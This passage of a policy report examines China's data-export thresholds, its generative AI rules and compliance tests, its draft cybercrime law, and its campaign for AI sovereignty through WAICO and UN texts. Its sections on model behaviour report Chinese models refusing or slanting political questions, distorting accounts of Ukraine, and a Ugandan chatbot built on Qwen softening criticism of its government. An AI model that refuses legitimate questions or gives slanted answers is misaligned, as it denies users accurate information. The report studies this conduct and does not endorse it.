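The new thresholds are 100,000 and one million people, with the count restarting each January. Below 100,000, the retailer must still inform its customers, assess the risks and obtain consent where the law requires it. The limits for sensitive data are much stricter, and a company needs a security assessment once it has exported such data on 10,000 people.

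The 2024 provisions also exempt many routine transfers, such as those needed to book a hotel or manage staff. They address the old uncertainty over "important data" by letting a company treat its data as not important unless the authorities have notified it otherwise or publicly classified the data as important. This makes compliance much easier for businesses, but the government still decides which data is important and can add to the category at any time.

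### Generative AI

The CAC and six other bodies issued China's main rules for chatbots and image generators, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The measures' stated aims include national security and the public interest, but not sovereignty. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in China, including services run from abroad. They do not apply to a laboratory that develops a model without offering it to the Chinese public.

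Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and may not generate content that incites subversion, harms the national image or undermines national unity. Most of these rules come from Article 13 of the Cybersecurity Law, but they place a heavier burden on AI companies than on social media platforms, which have to remove prohibited posts by their users. This is because the measures treat a chatbot's provider as the producer of what the chatbot writes.

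Training data must come from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and include personal information only with consent or another legal basis. The CAC's draft of April 2023 would have required providers to guarantee that the data was true and accurate, which no provider could do for text collected from across the internet. The final version requires them to take effective measures to improve the data's quality.

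A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, the CAC can have it blocked by "technical measures", much as Article 52 provides for web pages. Foreign companies can enter the Chinese market through a local partner. HRIC reported in July 2026 that Apple had won approval for its AI features in China on condition that it build in Alibaba's Qwen model and work with the search company Baidu.

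### How a model passes

The measures do not explain how a company can show that its model complies. China's cybersecurity standards committee explained this in a technical document in February 2024, which became the basis of a national standard in force since November 2025. The document lists 31 risks, beginning with violations of core socialist values. Developers compile their own question banks and test the model on random samples from them.

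| What the test checks | Minimum questions in the bank | Minimum sample | Result required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are acceptable, across all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Whether the model refuses what it should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether it answers what it should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The last test prevents developers from avoiding risk by making the model refuse all political questions. Its questions must cover subjects including China's political system, history and national image, so the model has to discuss them acceptably.

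The document applies the same approach to training data. Developers must check at least 4,000 items by hand, and at least 96% of them must be acceptable. Developers may not collect from a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. HRIC cites a July 2026 report by the Resilience Innovation Lab and the Strategic China Policy Group, which found that China's technical standards for generative AI increasingly include political requirements.

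### Later AI rules

Since September 2025, AI-generated content has had to carry a label that users can see or hear and another in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. Platforms must check for these labels and warn users about content that appears to be AI-generated. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement of AI rules intensified in 2026 and that labelling was one of the main causes.

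Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law also commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing power, improving ethical rules, and monitoring risks more closely. It belongs to the investment strategy more than to content control, and it does not mention sovereignty, although Article 1 does.

In April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued rules, effective 15 July, for AI companions and other human-like services. Providers must assess safety and report to the regulator before launch and again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. The rules' aims are again national security, the public interest and individual rights, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction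 Services Take Effect* (2026).

China still has no general AI law. The State Council's 2026 agenda calls for faster work on one, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). The legislative plan of the NPCSC (2026), the standing committee of China's legislature, lists AI only among subjects for research and drafting.

The AI rules apply the doctrine without naming it. Both their list of forbidden content and their power to block services from abroad come from a law that names the doctrine.

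### How Chinese models answer political questions

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, a peer-reviewed article in PNAS Nexus, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese models and five American ones the same 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama models refused fewer than 3%. When the Chinese models answered, their answers were shorter and more often inaccurate.

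The study shows a large difference but cannot show that the CAC's rules caused it. Chinese developers train their models on an already censored internet and may also be more cautious than the law requires. The gap persisted in English, which suggests that Chinese-language training data is not the whole explanation, but the English answers don't show whether a legal requirement or a company's own caution is responsible. A better test would compare versions of one model from before and after its filing with the CAC, or versions sold inside and outside China. The models in the study are also older than those now on sale.

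More recent evidence is less systematic. HRIC asked Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, to evaluate Xi Jinping and to explain what happened in China on 4 June 1989. The model avoided both questions, though it gave a detailed evaluation of Donald Trump.

Foreign models refuse some political criticism too. HRIC also describes a test by Meta's Oversight Board of ten leading models, some from outside China. The models refused 34% of requests for political criticism involving restrictive countries, compared with 14% for more permissive ones. A model's refusal to criticise China's leaders is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that Chinese law is the cause.

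### The draft cybercrime law

Since 2024 the government has eased its rules on data that companies send out of China, but it has been tightening control over information that people in China receive. On 31 January 2026 the Ministry of Public Security published a 68-article draft Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law, which it presents as a response to organised online crime. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) calls for the bill to be scrapped but accepts that fraud and child pornography are legitimate concerns.

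Under Article 44 of the draft, the authorities may block illegal information from abroad, and network operators must carry out the blocking promptly and report it to the police. Article 52 of the Cybersecurity Law has provided for such blocking since 2017, although *New PRC Cybercrime Law Heralds Digital Iron Curtain* (Nie, 2026) describes Article 44 as writing the Great Firewall into formal law. The draft's additions mostly concern speakers abroad and people who help others get past the firewall.

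Article 14 would prohibit the "illegal" production, sale, provision or use of tools that have the function of evading official supervision. Nie concludes that this covers VPNs regardless of the user's intent, and worries about multinational companies that rely on them. China already bans providing VPNs without approval, and the word "illegal" may leave room for those the state has approved. But the draft does not explicitly exempt businesses, so whether a company could use a VPN would depend on how the police interpret the article.

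The draft would also let the authorities freeze the Chinese assets of foreigners who produce or spread information that "harms the interests" of China, and bar them from the country. This goes well beyond the data laws, because the authorities could punish a foreign newspaper for an article that was lawful where it was published.

These changes are compatible with easier data exports. Exporting a retailer's customer list helps trade and poses little political risk, while letting in a foreign news site does little for trade and poses more political risk. The government still decides what may cross the border in both cases, and it has chosen to let more commercial data through.

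The bill is still a draft. The ministry closed its consultation on 2 March 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *User/subject right in Law on the Prevention and Control of Cybercrime* (2026) showed no further step as of June. NPC Observer's *Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law of the People’s Republic of China* records that the law was a backup item in the legislature's plan every year from 2021 to 2025. The NPCSC left it out of the 2026 plan and did not add it when revising the plan in April, but the plan leaves room for unlisted bills.

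The plan does list cyberbullying, alongside AI, as a subject for drafting. On 29 July the CAC published a draft cyberbullying law that also covers AI-enabled abuse, according to AsiaOne's *China releases draft cyberbullying law covering AI-enabled abuse* (2026). *Internet platforms violating rules may face fines up to 10 million yuan* (Du, 2026) reports that the draft would hold organisations and individuals abroad accountable for bullying people or organisations in China.

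## How China argues for sovereignty in international AI governance

Between 2020 and 2026, China proposed or joined five international texts that apply sovereignty to data and AI. The early texts mostly concern a state's control over what happens on its territory. By July 2026, China was also arguing that every state should be free to choose its own AI suppliers.

### From data to AI products

Foreign minister Wang Yi proposed the Global Initiative on Data Security in September 2020, while the Trump administration was trying to push Chinese apps and telecoms firms out of American networks. Under the initiative, states would respect each other's sovereignty and jurisdiction over data. They would not obtain data in another country from companies or individuals without that country's permission, and they would not make their own companies bring home data collected abroad. The last pledge addressed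 the American fear that Chinese firms overseas would send their users' data to Beijing.

In October 2023, Xi announced the *Global AI Governance Initiative*, a set of principles published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Its main sentence on sovereignty is that suppliers should "respect other countries' national sovereignty and strictly abide by their laws". The Chinese version adds that they should accept those countries' legal jurisdiction. A Chinese or American company selling a chatbot in Brazil would therefore have to follow Brazilian law. The initiative also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or to intervene in another country's "social systems". It calls for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI, and condemns "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, an obvious reference to American limits on chip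 sales to China.

The phrase "digital sovereignty" entered these texts through BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India and China. In a joint statement of 6 July 2025, BRICS leaders called "digital sovereignty and the right to development" key to global AI governance. Yaqiu Wang, a fellow at the University of Chicago, quotes the line in *China Brief Volume 26, Issue 5* (Hope, Nie and colleagues, 2026). European politicians had already used the term for years.

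Three weeks after the BRICS statement, the World AI Conference in Shanghai published the 13-point *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The plan lists "respecting national sovereignty" among its principles and repeats it in a passage on the UN. The rest is mostly about practical matters such as data centres, energy use, technical standards and training, and the plan is the least assertive of the five texts.

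On 6 July 2026, China's ambassador in Geneva defined digital sovereignty at a UN meeting as a country's right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides", according to *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Two weeks later, China submitted *China’s Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), also from the ministry, to the UN's new permanent forum on cyber security. It says that states have the right to choose their own path of AI development and to "independently choose AI technologies, products, and services". It adds: "No country should be forced to take sides." The ministry's announcement, *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026), presents respect for digital sovereignty as an important principle that China is putting forward after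 cyber sovereignty.

Xi already claimed a right to choose a path of development and a model of regulation in his 2015 speech, but the right to choose products is new. It protects a government from foreign objections to what it buys, whereas the 2015 rights mainly protect it from objections to how it regulates.

Under China's definition of digital sovereignty, the United States would violate a country's sovereignty by threatening to cut off its supply of American chips if its government ran its tax service on a Chinese model. It is less clear that an unconditional refusal to sell the chips would be a violation, because a right to choose among products does not oblige anyone to supply them. The paper addresses such refusals separately, calling for open supply chains and condemning "exclusionary arrangements".

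The right also belongs to countries rather than to the people in them. China's exclusion of most foreign chatbots is consistent with it, because the state has made the choice for users in China.

In *Widening scope of digital and AI governance* (2026), Cai Cuihong, a professor of international relations at Fudan University in Shanghai, widens the term to include autonomy in development, freedom of technological choice and an equal part in making the rules. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for free expression, sees little new in the paper. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), he describes it as promoting "cyber sovereignty", a phrase the paper never uses. He has a point about continuity, because the older claims remain in force. But the new principle could appeal to governments that the old one did not, because a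 country that dislikes Chinese censorship may still want the freedom to buy Chinese models.

### Who governs

The official wording on companies and civil society became firmer in 2026. The 2023 initiative welcomes companies, research institutes, civil organisations and individuals, and encourages "active involvement from multiple stakeholders". The last point of the 2025 plan is headed "Building an inclusive multi-stakeholder governance model". It provides for companies to hold dialogues and researchers to set up platforms for exchange, but gives neither group a share in decisions.

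In the 2026 paper, China says it wants to "uphold the leading role of the government and participation of all stakeholders". It adds that "state governance should not be replaced by private sector governance", and that international governance should not be replaced by that of a "small circle". The statement about the private sector rejects the multistakeholder model much more plainly than Xi's wording did in 2015. The audience may partly explain the paper's wording, since China wrote it for a UN forum on security between states, while the 2025 plan came out at a conference full of AI companies.

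The warning about private governance applies more strongly to AI than it did to domain names. A company that sells a model in a hundred countries decides what the model will refuse to do in all of them, unless local law intervenes. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a similar point in Shanghai in July 2026, saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Guterres wanted every nation to take part in governing AI, which doesn't rule out a role for participants other than states.

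According to the same passage of the paper, no country should unilaterally impose rules on others. China's own data and cybersecurity laws now cover conduct abroad, so Beijing would have to explain why they do not violate this principle.

### Common tests and moving data

The paper's proposals include global standards and a system for testing the risk levels of large AI models, as well as global principles for moving data across borders. These two proposals seem at first to conflict with sovereignty.

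How far common tests would intrude on a state depends on what they measure. *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (Tao and Sun, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, describes standards for cybersecurity risk, as does Cai. The official English text does not limit them to cybersecurity. Governments with very different politics could agree on a test of whether a model helps someone break into a power station's computers, but hardly on whether its political answers are acceptable. Few other governments would adopt China's domestic standard, which starts with violations of core socialist values.

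A state that freely accepts a common standard is still exercising its sovereignty. Verification is harder to reconcile with sovereignty. If foreign inspectors tested a Chinese model before its release, Beijing would give up some control at home. If each government tested only its own companies, the others would have to trust the results. The paper does not settle who would do the testing, and the answer would show a good deal about how much sovereignty China is prepared to pool.

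The 2025 plan's proposal on data is easier to reconcile with sovereignty. It called for a "lawful, orderly and free flow of data", and the word "lawful" leaves each government free to set conditions. China's own data export rules work roughly this way. Zhang Linghan, who heads an institute of AI law in Beijing, told the *Global Times* that rules on jurisdiction over data still need work.

### Shanghai, Geneva and Wuzhen

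China has also set up its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Serbia, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) listed 37 members by early August. The list does not include the United States, India or any EU country.

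Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law in Greece, goes through the agreement article by article. WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Its functions are to:

- match members that need AI technology with members that can supply it
- help members build up their own AI capacity
- align development strategies, governance rules and technical standards
- encourage joint research and open-source development
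- promote global AI governance that converges with the UN's work

None of these lets the organisation inspect a company or ban a model. Magliveras thinks the organisation might one day produce binding principles, but for now it looks like a forum combined with a trade broker.

A Council of all members takes decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council works by consensus. If that fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, with at least two-thirds of all members attending. With 29 members, 20 would have to attend, and if all 20 voted, 14 votes would be enough. Magliveras puts the number at 13, which is slightly under two-thirds. These rules give China no veto, which is in keeping with its talk of sovereign equality. Members pay annual contributions, and the Council may also accept money from companies and individuals, provided it does not distort the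 organisation's purposes.

The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China was the first of the then 38 founding members to ratify, which left two more ratifications needed.

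Caixin Global (2026) notes that WAICO operates outside the UN system. This is awkward for China, whose 2025 plan calls the UN the "main channel" and whose 2023 initiative supported discussions within the UN framework on an institution to govern AI. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026) records that the BRICS leaders had also rejected fragmentation and duplication in AI governance. China replies that the bodies will help each other, and in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, Ma (2025) looked forward to "mutual reinforcement" between WAICO and the UN's own forum. Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. Caster sees WAICO as a parallel institution led by Beijing that can train officials and set standards until Chinese practice seems normal.

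The UN forum Ma had in mind is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created in August 2025 together with a scientific panel of 40 experts. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026 and discussed the panel's preliminary findings. Magliveras points out that neither body can make binding law and that no AI treaty is under discussion at the UN. This gives WAICO an opportunity, but it has not yet shown that it can do more than the UN bodies. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the Slovak think tank CEIAS, thinks WAICO may mostly bring together AI projects that China already runs with individual countries. She expects norms to spread through Chinese infrastructure and models more than through WAICO's documents. HRIC reports that the Chinese government promised developing countries 5,000 places for AI training and study over five years.

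Xi set out his four principles at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in 2015. At the November 2026 conference, the emphasis was on sharing technology. About 1,800 delegates from 138 countries and regions attended under the slogan "Open Source and Openness, Joint Contribution and Shared Benefits". Li promised technology transfer, and a pavilion displayed DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, two families of Chinese models that anyone may download. Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit opens with shared vision* (2026) does not mention sovereignty. Spain's second deputy prime minister spoke at the opening, whereas Western governments had sent embassy staff in 2015.

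### The case for a choice of suppliers

A US government action gave China its best argument for sovereignty in AI governance. On 12 June 2026, the US government moved to bar people outside the United States from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, on national security grounds. Anthropic suspended both worldwide. Tao and Sun, citing Reuters, add that European lawmakers renewed their calls for digital independence from the United States. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) recounts that the Commerce Department used export controls to force the withdrawal and that the models returned on 1 July.

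A hospital in Lisbon that had built its records system on Fable would have lost access for 19 days through no fault of its own. The BRICS statement came a year before the withdrawal, so the principle cannot have been a response to it. But after June it was harder to dismiss dependence on American suppliers as a Chinese talking point, and Blablová thinks that rapid changes in US policy might make China look like the more predictable partner.

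Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that make up each model, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. This protects users from losing access, because a government cannot switch off a copy on a server in another country. The leading Chinese companies release many of their models with open weights.

Yao's team at Fudan University describes how Malaysia has built what it calls a sovereign AI system from Chinese parts. A local company runs DeepSeek's models on Chinese AI chips, and a national laboratory has adapted models from the Chinese company Z.ai. Malaysia now has an alternative to American suppliers, but it still depends on a foreign country for chips and newer models. Beijing could restrict those just as Washington restricted Fable. Alicia García Herrero, an economist quoted by CEIAS, says that companies that give their models away struggle to profit from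 them and may lack the money to keep up.

Cai acknowledges that autonomy is "more a principle than a reality" for many developing countries and that both China and the United States shape the options open to others. About 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025, and 5G networks covered 84% of the population in high-income countries but only 4% in low-income ones. A right to choose is of little use to countries without cheap computing power and trained engineers. WAICO's training and matchmaking could help, if its members pay for them.

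### What the texts leave out

Wang argues that China's AI texts put the state first and offer few commitments on individual rights. The 2025 plan promises to protect privacy and data security, but it does not mention freedom of expression or access to information, the rights that a censored chatbot most affects.

Wang's March 2026 description is largely accurate, but the 2023 initiative also opposes discrimination by ethnicity, belief or gender and calls for protecting the "legitimate rights and interests of various groups". China's texts therefore recognise some individual interests, but not the ones that would let people criticise a government. The paper that China submitted in July 2026 fits her argument even better, because the only rights it mentions are those of countries.

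She also finds that China's actions don't match its claim to champion inclusive AI, because in 2024 it did not sign the Council of Europe's AI convention or endorse a blueprint on military AI at a summit in Seoul. This part of her case is fairly weak. A government may favour cooperation and still dislike a particular text, and the United States, like China, stayed out of a declaration on military AI in early 2026. Magliveras notes that nobody had ratified the Council of Europe's convention by August.

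The BRICS statement called for respect for linguistic and ethnic diversity and for less bias in AI systems. Wang contrasts this with a report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which found that China uses language models in minority languages to deepen its surveillance and control of ethnic minorities. She also cites European assessments in which leading Chinese models gave distorted information about Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Exporting such models would be hard to reconcile with China's 2023 commitment against using AI to spread disinformation, though distortions picked up in training don't prove an intent to deceive.

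### A Ugandan chatbot

A case in Uganda tests both arguments. Ernest Mwebaze, a former Google scientist, used Qwen to develop Sunflower, an AI system that advises Ugandan farmers on weather and crops in their own languages. According to Xinhua, Mwebaze picked Qwen because it handled Ugandan languages better, cost less and was easier to customise. Xinhua presents this as a success for open-source AI, and on these facts it is, because a Ugandan developer chose the product that suited local needs without pressure from anyone. Uganda was not on the list of WAICO's members in August.

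In December 2025, the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, examined a Ugandan chatbot. Its developers had built it by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen-3, that is, training the finished model further on their own material. Wang does not name the chatbot in her summary, but it is very probably Sunflower. The project found that the chatbot repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China and softened criticism of Uganda's government.

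The first finding is to be expected if Qwen's political training survives fine-tuning. The China Media Project had earlier studied companies outside China that offered DeepSeek's model, and found that some had tried to remove its bias in favour of the Communist Party, not always successfully, while others had not tried. The second finding is more surprising, because China's content rules do not protect Ugandan politicians. Qwen may have learned to be cautious about criticising governments in general, the Ugandan training material may have been cautiously written, or the developers may have wanted to avoid trouble. Fine-tuning an American open-weight model on the same Ugandan material and asking both chatbots the same questions would help to distinguish these explanations.

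How a model answers political questions matters little to a farmer who wants to know when to plant beans, but it matters to someone who asks the same system about an election. The developer could weigh Qwen's price and its grasp of local languages, but its political answers are harder to judge before people start using it, and those users had no part in choosing the model.

Digital sovereignty gives the users no remedy either. Under China's texts, the Ugandan state could object if a foreign chatbot undermined its social order or broke its laws. Here the chatbot's answers about the Ugandan government are mild, so the government has little reason to complain. Only a right held by the users themselves, such as the right to seek and receive information, would help them.
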